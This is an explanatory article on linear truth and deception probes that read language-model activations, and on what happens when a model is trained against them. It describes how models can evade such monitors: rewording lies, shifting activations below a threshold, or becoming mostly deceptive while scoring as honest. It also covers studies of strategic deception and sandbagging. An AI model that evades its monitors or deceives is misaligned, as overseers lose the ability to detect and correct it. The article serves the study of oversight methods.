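# What happens to a truth probe once the model is trained against it

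## What a truth probe is and how it becomes a reward

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates whether a statement is true or whether a response is honest. Researchers first used probes to study what a model represents at each stage of its computation. They now also use them as monitors, because a model's activations can show signs of deception even when its text looks harmless, and a probe can detect those signs with very little compute.

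A developer who already uses a probe to monitor a model may also want to train the model with it, rewarding responses that the probe scores as honest. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists probe scores as a possible training signal for future work, but leaves open how well probes would work once training optimises for their scores. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A probe's score can improve because the responses become more honest, or because the activations and wording change in ways that make the probe score them wrongly.

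### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. A stack of layers then revises that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector's path through the layers the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, performs a computation, and adds the result back. After layer 20, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

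The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. In large models the residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and whatever a layer writes to it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The stream can therefore hold information that never reaches the output text, which is why it is plausible to look for deception there. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live systems, the residual stream is now the standard place to attach a probe.

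### Fitting and scoring a probe

Fitting starts from labelled examples, say 500 true statements and 500 false ones. The researcher runs each through the model, records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle, and looks for a weighting of their entries that separates the two groups. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard linear form. For a text of $n$ tokens with activation vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the probe computes

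$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j, \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+b)}}$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ a constant, and $p$ a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression chooses the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\ell_i\log p_i+(1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. This loss punishes confident mistakes most. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a text lies along it. The language model's own weights do not change during the fitting, and since the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe adds almost nothing to the bill.

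Truth probes are built in many ways. Some read only the final token of a statement, as in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). Others skip the regression and use the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the direction. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed probes that now screen requests to Google's Gemini for cyber-attacks, found that a bigger problem than the choice of method was that probes fitted on short prompts failed on long ones. A probe is dependable only on inputs that resemble the data it was fitted on, and training a model changes the text and the activations that the probe receives.

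To classify responses with a probe, researchers set a threshold and flag every response that scores above it as deceptive. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe scores honest responses above deceptive ones more often than not.

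A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined lies in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. One probe ranked these lies well above honest answers, yet caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses. When deception is rare, most flags can also be false. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a probe with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones out of every 100,000. If training penalised every flagged response, more than 90% of the penalties would go to honest ones.

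### Three meanings of "truth"

A "truth" probe may read whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, or whether the model is being deceptive. These come apart in quite ordinary cases:

| Response | True? | Represented as true? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose training data taught it that cakes bake at 450°F puts that temperature in a recipe | No | Yes | No |
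| A model playing Aristotle, at the user's request, asserts that the Sun orbits the Earth | No | No | No |
| A model acting as a company spokesperson lists real safety features in order to hide a known fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cake example comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a falsehood as established. They then fitted truth probes on unrelated general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. So these probes track something closer to what the model represents as true than to what is true. The two usually match because the training data is usually accurate.

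The Aristotle case suggests the same thing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained the same model to speak as various historical figures. It took on the assigned identity in 98% of tests and readily asserted the figures' outdated beliefs. The probe scores of those beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

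The two studies differ, however, on the effect of prompting. Slocum and colleagues found that a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) could also flip the probe's classification, even though the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts had little effect. The prompts may explain the difference, since one group's argued for a falsehood and the other's described a character. The difference also suggests some caution about the word "belief". Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

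The scores need similar caution. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the usual probes classify every statement as true or false, even statements about things that were not in the model's training data. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot tell true from false for that statement. A reward proportional to the score assumes that the score measures how true a statement is, which the fitting procedure does not ensure.

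Probes for deception need different labels. Al Zami and colleagues say a model lies when it contradicts its own belief, which they define as the answer it gives reliably when nothing in the situation pushes it towards lying. Honest errors therefore don't count as lies. A common way to fit a deception probe is with instruction pairs, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researcher puts the same factual sentence in the model's response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and fits the probe to tell which instruction came before. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens, so the probe works on "The blue whale is the..." before the sentence states anything true or false. This leaves the probe to detect the effect of the instruction, which they interpret as intent.

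Sometimes the data used to fit a probe is consistent with more than one account of what the probe detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always identical, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be detecting either. With rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one must equal 1 minus its AUROC for the other. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. The ally-fitted probe then scored 0.006 as a truth detector, but a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't mean the model had hidden the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and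 the prompt stated the bit outright, so its score shows only that the information was still readable.

### How well deception probes work before anyone trains against them

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report the best-known results in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted probes on instruction pairs and simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The team still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

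*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025), a summary of the same study, reports that the probe fires on honest confessions of earlier deception, and in one case on a plainly honest response for no reason the team could identify. The probe also fires far less on ordinary chat than on honest text about deception-related situations, so it may partly be detecting the topic. The headline figure uses a threshold set on unrelated chat, so it is a poor guide to how often the probe would flag an honest model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. GPT-4o, judging from the transcript alone, did about as well as the best probes.

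Probes score lower in later tests that cover more kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues fitted instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B and evaluated them on ten datasets. The default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a dataset in which the model lies to win a game, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on one in which a role or an incentive pushes the model to deny facts it knows. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from a collection written to target types of deception such as concealment, evasion or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for under 3%.

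The 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the scores. When they instead chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. So matching helps, but less reliably than the average suggests. In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave a truthful answer to an awkward question about the 737 MAX, and the default probe flagged it as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A reward built on that probe would have penalised the model for that truthful answer.

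In the most recent results, Al Zami and colleagues tested detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses produced by four open models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in the same dataset, which is much stricter than setting it on unrelated chat. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. The gap between this and the earlier 95–99% reflects differences in the lies and detectors as well as the thresholds, but the stricter test is closer to what a training signal has to do, since training compares responses to the same or similar prompts.

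They also traced a detector's apparent success to wording. In the denied-knowledge set, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were versions of "I do not know". Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. When they compared only lies and honest denials that used identical words, their three main role-play-based detectors did no better than random directions on two of the four models. A model trained against such a detector could evade it by rewording its lies.

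### Can any probe capture truth?

These are failures of particular probes, and better data might fix them. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that one kind of failure can't be fixed. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own complete truth predicate. Any probe that labels sentences TRUE or FALSE will mislabel the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE," because the sentence is false if the probe outputs TRUE and true if it outputs FALSE. This holds for any probe architecture, since the construction needs only a language that can describe the probe.

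One reply is to allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The classic liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", then has a consistent value of $1/2$, because its truth $x$ must equal $1-x$. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent value whenever a sentence's truth depends continuously on its own score. But the truth of "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" jumps when the score reaches 0.5, so it has no consistent value. A monitor with a threshold makes the same kind of jump, so allowing degrees of truth doesn't remove the contradiction there.

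Jansma also ran the attack on a toy probe for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, fitted on 120 sentences. The probe correctly classified 94% of 36 held-out ordinary sentences, but its scores on the diagonal sentences were erratic. Self-reference alone did not cause the erratic scores, since the probe classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly.

The argument matters very little for ordinary factual claims. It proves that every probe errs on at least one sentence, but it places no limit on accuracy over sentences that don't mention the probe, such as claims about capitals, drug doses or what a program does. It applies equally to human fact-checkers, since one can always write "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false." It also covers only probes meant to track truth in the world, not probes for deception or for what a model represents as true. The toy probe's other mistakes were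 all on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", and training is far more likely to exploit ordinary gaps like these than sentences about the probe itself.

### How a probe enters training

The most direct way to train a model against the probe is to add the deception score to the training loss and let the gradient flow through the probe. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, so with a linear probe, each update pushes the model's activations away from the direction $w$. The penalty can fall without any change in the model's text.

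Reinforcement learning is less direct. The model generates responses, each receives a reward that includes the probe's score, and training makes the well-rewarded responses more likely. Here the score is just a number attached to a finished response. A little calculus shows how the two routes relate. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces response $y$, $r(y)$ for the task reward, $h_\theta(y)$ for the activations, $s$ for the deception score and $\lambda$ for its weight. The expected reward is

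$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)-\lambda\, s(h_\theta(y))\big]$$

and its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\lambda s(h_\theta(y)))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla s(h_\theta(y))\big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the left-hand part, which shifts probability from some responses to others. A penalty whose gradient passes through the probe supplies the right-hand part, which changes the activations that accompany a given response. This is the main reason to expect the penalty to damage a probe faster than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning can still damage the probe, because the same weights produce both text and activations, and updates aimed at one will also change the other. In a long response, the early text also shapes the activations at later tokens, so a model could learn to write in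 ways that lower the probe's score.

A developer can also use the score once, to label or choose training data. The probe scores existing responses, the developer keeps the high-scoring ones or marks the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and the model then trains without the probe. The probe's mistakes still get into the data, but training cannot find new ones. If the developer repeats the cycle with responses from the trained model, the probe again provides some feedback on the model's own outputs.

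For any route that scores responses during training, the developer must choose which model's activations the probe reads. In a live reading, the probe reads the activations of the model being trained. In a frozen-copy reading, the developer runs that model's text through an unchanged copy of the original model, and the probe reads the copy's activations. These don't depend on $\theta$, so the right-hand part of the gradient is zero, and the trained model can influence its score only through what it writes.

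A frozen copy of the model may lack whatever makes a response a lie. Al Zami and colleagues tested models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a fact about the user, and ran each transcript through the original model as a control. If a detector separated lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model, it would be responding to that model's internal state rather than to the text, and a probe on a frozen copy would miss that signal. Probing the live model carries a different risk, because training can move the truth direction even when nobody is optimising against a probe. Sturgeon and colleagues found this in models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. In one of them, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The original probe still detected the changes they were measuring,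 so a rotation of this size does not necessarily make the probe fail.

Developers must also choose whether to train on responses the model generates as it learns (on-policy) or on a fixed set of responses (off-policy). On-policy training keeps producing new text, so it has many more chances to find and reinforce responses that the probe scores wrongly. It also applies the probe to text that differs from its fitting data. An instruction-pair probe is fitted on sentences that researchers wrote for the model, and Al Zami and colleagues cite evidence that probes perform worse when fitted on text the model did not generate.

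The usual brake on all this is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally the model as it stood before training. With $R$ for the whole reward, the model now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every response the same probability. If the reward depends only on the text, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. When two responses differ in reward by 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 1.6 if $\beta=1$, and by about 148 if $\beta=0.1$. A small scoring error by the probe can therefore dominate the model's behaviour when $\beta$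 is small.

But the KL penalty applies to outputs, not activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting aside some details of normalisation, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The KL penalty for such a rotation would be zero, but a frozen probe, whose parameters stay fixed during training, would now read along the wrong direction. Training is unlikely to find an exact rotation, and no term in reinforcement learning rewards finding one. However, a gradient penalty through the probe pushes the activations directly, and the KL penalty doesn't prevent changes that leave the text the same. The KL penalty protects the probe much better when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, because the model being trained can then influence the score only through its text. The penalty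 keeps that text close to the kind the model wrote before training, and a developer can check the probe on that kind of text in advance.

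## How to tell whether a probe has stopped tracking truth

If training against a deception probe has any effect, the probe usually flags fewer responses afterwards. The model may have become more honest, which is what the developer wanted. But it may also lie as often as before, for one of these reasons:

- All the scores have dropped, for lies and honest responses alike, so most lies now fall below a fixed threshold.
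- The information has moved to another direction in the activations, which the old probe doesn't read.
- The information is still in the activations, but no linear probe can read it.
- The model no longer represents the behaviour as dishonest.

A developer can correct a shift in the probe's scores by moving the threshold, and a change in the truth direction by refitting the probe. A non-linear probe may recover information that a linear one can't. But if the model has come to represent a falsehood as true, it isn't lying when it repeats that falsehood, so a better deception probe won't help.

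### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a probe's scores for lies follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, its scores for honest responses have mean 0 and the same spread, and the threshold is 1. The probe then flags 84% of lies and 16% of honest responses. Its AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{lie}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(1.41)=0.92$$

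where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Only the gap between the two means enters this formula.

If every score drops by 2, the gap is still 2 and the AUROC is still 0.92. The probe looks broken because the old threshold now catches only 16% of lies, but moving the threshold to −1 restores the original rates.

Suppose instead that honest scores stay where they were and the gap shrinks to 0.5. The AUROC falls to 0.64, and no threshold restores the old performance. To catch 84% of lies again, the developer would need a threshold of −0.5, which also flags 69% of honest responses.

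The table adds one more assumption, that 40% of responses were lies before training.

| | Share of lies | Lies flagged | Honest responses flagged | All responses flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 84% | 16% | 43% | 0.92 |
| The model lies less | 9% | 84% | 16% | 22% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 2 | 40% | 16% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.92 |
| The gap shrinks to 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 16% | 22% | 0.64 |

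A developer who counts only flags can't distinguish a model that has largely stopped lying from a probe that has largely stopped working, because the flag rate is 22% in both cases. The 6% rate is more informative. If honest responses still scored as before, the probe would flag 16% of them even if the model never lied, so a lower rate means that the scores of honest responses have changed too.

AUROC can also mislead, because it can be low even when the model's activations haven't changed. Suppose training replaces every flagged lie with an honest response and changes nothing else. About 6 lies per 100 responses remain, all of which the probe missed from the start. The AUROC on these lies is only about 0.67, although the activations for any given text are the same as before training. A low AUROC on the trained model's remaining lies is therefore weak evidence that its activations have changed.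 To check whether they have, the developer can run lies stored from before training through the trained model.

### How the activations can drift

Training can easily produce a uniform shift in probe scores, at least when the gradient passes through a linear probe. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, subtracting $2w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ from every token's activations lowers every score by 2. Something close to this happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trained models against a frozen probe for harmful content. The penalty applied to any token scoring above −1, in both harmful and harmless responses. Scores for both groups fell together. The average harmful score fell below the threshold of 0, but the groups stayed separable and the model still complied with harmful requests.

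In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that training with a penalty based on a toxicity probe slightly lowered the probe's AUROC. They also suspect that the scores shrank but mostly kept their order, so that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. A threshold is reliable only for the kind of data used to set it, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). A developer who resets the threshold after training therefore needs honest responses from the trained model.

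Changes in a probe's direction are harder to interpret, because many different directions can separate the same two groups in a space with so many dimensions. In the harmfulness study, a linear probe refitted during the model's training turned by up to about 90° from its original direction. This does not necessarily mean that the model's representation was completely reorganised. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes on different samples of 500 responses, with no training of the model in between, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between them, which corresponds to an angle of about 76°.

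A better test is whether the old probe still works on the new activations. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applied this test to an image model retrained to recognise individual animals. The directions that encoded an animal's sex before and after retraining had a cosine similarity of 0.95 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last. Probes still transferred well between the two versions in most layers, and did worse only near the output.

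Any training causes some drift, so the developer needs a baseline. This drift seems to be small for truth probes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a probe fitted on the base version of Mistral-7B classified statements about cities with 95.8% accuracy on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 95.9% for a probe fitted on that version. The token position the probe reads may matter more. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied information about a text's authorship and found that probes reading the tokens of the text changed little with post-training. At the last position, just before the answer, the information became harder to read in four of six model families. A probe that reads only the final token could therefore weaken for reasons unrelated to the reward. The best control is a second model trained the same way but without the probe's score.

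Information can also survive in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose two entries of a model's activations had the same sign when it lied and opposite signs when it was honest. Any weighted sum of the two entries would be useless for detecting lies, but their product would separate lies from honest responses perfectly. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, suggests that non-linear probes may keep working where linear ones fail, and that a developer who has trained against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one afterwards. Nanda offers both as guesses that still need testing.

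The last possibility is that the model's representation of the facts has changed, as the false facts implanted by Slocum and colleagues illustrate. In a stricter test than the one described earlier, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and fitted probes specifically to tell false statements from true ones, each time leaving out the topic they would test on. These probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues warn that even the probes' successes may have come from detecting traces of the synthetic documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise, rather than from detecting the model's disbelief.

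Training a model against a monitor can leave it unclear whether the model intends to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to summarise loan applications, with a reward that favoured some nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question. If they are right, a deception probe would be correct not to flag these summaries, even though they mislead the reader.

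### What each measurement can show

The developer first needs an estimate of how often the trained model lies that doesn't depend on any probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used GPT-4o as a judge and found that it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in 90% of its responses from one that lies in 10%, but not 2% from zero, because a judge that mislabels 9% of honest responses would produce a measured lie rate of 9% for a model that never lies.

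Some tests instead compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. One example is the MASK benchmark, which the harmfulness study also used for its experiments on honesty. If training has changed the neutral answer as well, the two answers agree and the model passes even if both are false. The developer should therefore also check the answers against the facts.

The next step is to test the training probe itself on labelled responses, measuring both its AUROC and its flag rates at the old threshold. Both are needed because a shift in all the scores changes the flag rates but not the AUROC.

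Held-out probes, which the developer fitted before training and never used in it, help show whether the damage is specific to the training probe. Wehner and Fritz treat a high AUROC on held-out probes as a sign that the model hasn't simply learned to fool the probe it trained against. The geometry partly supports this. If two probes have weight vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.25, shifting the activations along the first probe's direction to lower its score by 2 lowers the second probe's score by only 0.5. In the worked example, a held-out probe at the same threshold would still catch 69% of lies, against 16% for the training probe. But held-out probes usually come from the same kind of data as the training probe, and if that data led them all to rely on the same wording, a model can evade them all by changing its wording.

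A developer can fit a new probe on the trained model's activations to test whether information about truth is still linearly readable. If the new probe works where the old one fails, the information has moved. If the new probe also fails, the information may be gone or encoded non-linearly, or the developer may have had too few examples to fit the probe well.

The remaining measurement, the frozen-copy reading, separates changes in text from changes in activations. A developer who has responses from before and after training, and both versions of the model, can run the original probe on all four combinations of text and model. Old text in the old model gives the baseline. Old text in the new model isolates the drift in activations, new text in the old model isolates the change in wording, and new text in the new model combines the two.

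Cundy and Gleave trained one model against a detector that caught only 57% of lies, and 93% of the model's responses ended up deceptive. Almost all of the deceptive responses scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above honest responses, so a lower threshold would have caught those while producing more false positives. This looks much like the score shift in the harmfulness study, but Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations, so the drop must have come from what the trained model wrote.

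Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, compared probe readings from a frozen copy of the model with readings from the trained model. During training, they ran the probes on an unchanged copy of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and used the readings to reward the model for correcting or retracting its own false claims. Afterwards they used the probes to pick the best of 32 attempts, reading either the copy or the trained model, and the success rates were essentially the same. This is encouraging, but the test is lenient because picking the best attempt depends only on how the probe ranks them, so it would miss a uniform shift in the readings. The comparison also covered only one run. And because the reward never depended on the trained model's own activations, training did not directly reward changing them.

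The table shows the pattern to expect if only one explanation applies. The last row covers lies that the model has reworded to get past the probe, which can produce the same drop in flags.

| Explanation | Lies, by ground truth | Training probe | Held-out probes | Fresh linear probe | Original probe on a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies less | Fewer | AUROC holds on stored lies | AUROC holds on stored lies | Works, given enough lies to fit it | Flags fewer responses |
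| All scores have shifted | As many | Flags fewer lies, AUROC holds | AUROC holds, often with a smaller shift | Works | Still flags the lies |
| The information has changed direction | As many | AUROC falls | AUROC falls, perhaps by less | Works | Still flags the lies |
| The information is no longer linearly readable | As many | AUROC falls | AUROC falls | Fails, though a non-linear probe may work | Still flags the lies |
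| The model no longer represents the falsehood as false | As many false statements | Scores them as honest | Score them as honest | Fails, or detects only traces of the training | Still flags the statements |
| The model has reworded its lies | As many | Flags fewer lies | May still flag them | Usually works | Flags fewer lies |

Several of these will often happen together. For example, a model may lie less and also reword its remaining lies, which would lower both the lie rate and the probe's AUROC.

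### Why a fresh probe needs new lies

A fresh probe's result holds only for the kind of example the developer fitted and tested it on. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh probes separated harmful from harmless text about as well after training as before. The researchers fitted them on a dataset of 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions that the trained model had not written. The result shows that the trained model still represents the difference when it reads such text, but a probe might not recognise the model's own misbehaviour, which could come with different activations.

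In one example, the trained model had turned a request about bombs into a dessert recipe, and the fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". This could mean that the harmful concept is still detectable, as the researchers conclude, or that the probe had only learned to recognise dangerous-sounding words.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a partial check, which is to train a second classifier on the wording alone, without activations, and see how much of a probe's accuracy the wording could explain. For some published truth probes, the wording could explain very little. Probes fitted on statements comparing numbers reached 97% accuracy on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier scored 49%. But this check covers only the wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that honest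 and dishonest conditions became easier to separate in five models after fine-tuning on wrong answers, but cautions that the probes may be detecting signatures of the fine-tuning itself.

The better test is to fit a new probe on lies that the trained model tells without being told to lie. If training has worked, these lies will be rare. To collect 500 of them, a developer needs 1,250 responses if the model lies 40% of the time, but 50,000 if it lies 1% of the time, and someone has to label every response. A judge that is right 91% of the time can't do the labelling alone, because at the 1% rate most of the responses it marks as lies would be honest.

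Small samples also make the AUROC imprecise. After Wehner and Fritz trained their model on preferences between responses, only 11 to 15 of its 100 test responses were toxic. With 11 positive examples and 89 negative ones, an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12. With 500 of each, the margin would be about 0.02. The few lies that remain are unrepresentative too, because training has removed the ones the probe could catch.

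The obvious way to get more examples of lying is to make the model lie, either by instructing it to or by putting it in a situation that calls for it. Smith and colleagues doubt that such examples are the right kind. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter but explained in the same reply that it was disrupting the user's plan on purpose, so it was not really trying to deceive them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its probes were trained on falsehoods the model had not generated, and they still detected the model's own scheming in simulated tasks. However, such probes can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs.

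A developer can also test whether the information has only moved, using a map fitted without labels. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) trained image classifiers on one task after another and found that a linear translation between the old and new features restored most of the old probes' accuracy. For a language model, the developer could run the same ordinary text through the original and trained versions, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old, and apply the original probe to the mapped activations. If the probe regains its accuracy on stored lies, the information had only moved. But a map fitted on ordinary text may be wrong for the rare cases in which the trained model still lies, and the developer can't check this without examples of those cases.

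## What repeated refitting can achieve: performative stability

A developer whose probe has stopped working can fit a new one on the trained model's activations and continue training against it. The model then adapts to the new probe, so the developer has to refit again. If each round changes the probe less than the one before, the process settles on a probe that is still the best one after the model has trained against it. Otherwise the refitting never ends. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which the process settles.

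### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give the opposite example of a forecast of light traffic that becomes false because it draws drivers to the route.

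Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that arises once someone deploys that model, and the function $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution map. With $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

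$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The performative optimum $\theta_{PO}$ is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable point $\theta_{PS}$ meets a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here the data stay fixed at $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})$ while $\theta$ varies. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so refitting on those data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call the refitting procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developer deploys the current model, collects the resulting data and fits the best model to them:

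$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast shifts the probability in its own direction. The loss is the squared error.

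After the forecaster publishes $\theta_t$, the data have a bias of $\mu+\varepsilon\theta_t$, which becomes $\theta_{t+1}$ at the next refit. The stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.25 when $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. Starting from zero, refitting with these values gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and each round cuts the distance to 0.25 to a fifth.

To find the optimum, we have to include the effect of $\theta$ on the coin. The performative risk is then $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.333.

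| | $\theta$ | Forecast of heads when $X=1$ | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Second fit | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast is nearly 7 percentage points too high, yet its squared error is lower, because publishing it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces the loss by fitting the forecast to the coin, from steering, which reduces it by changing the coin. Repeated refitting reduces the loss only through learning.

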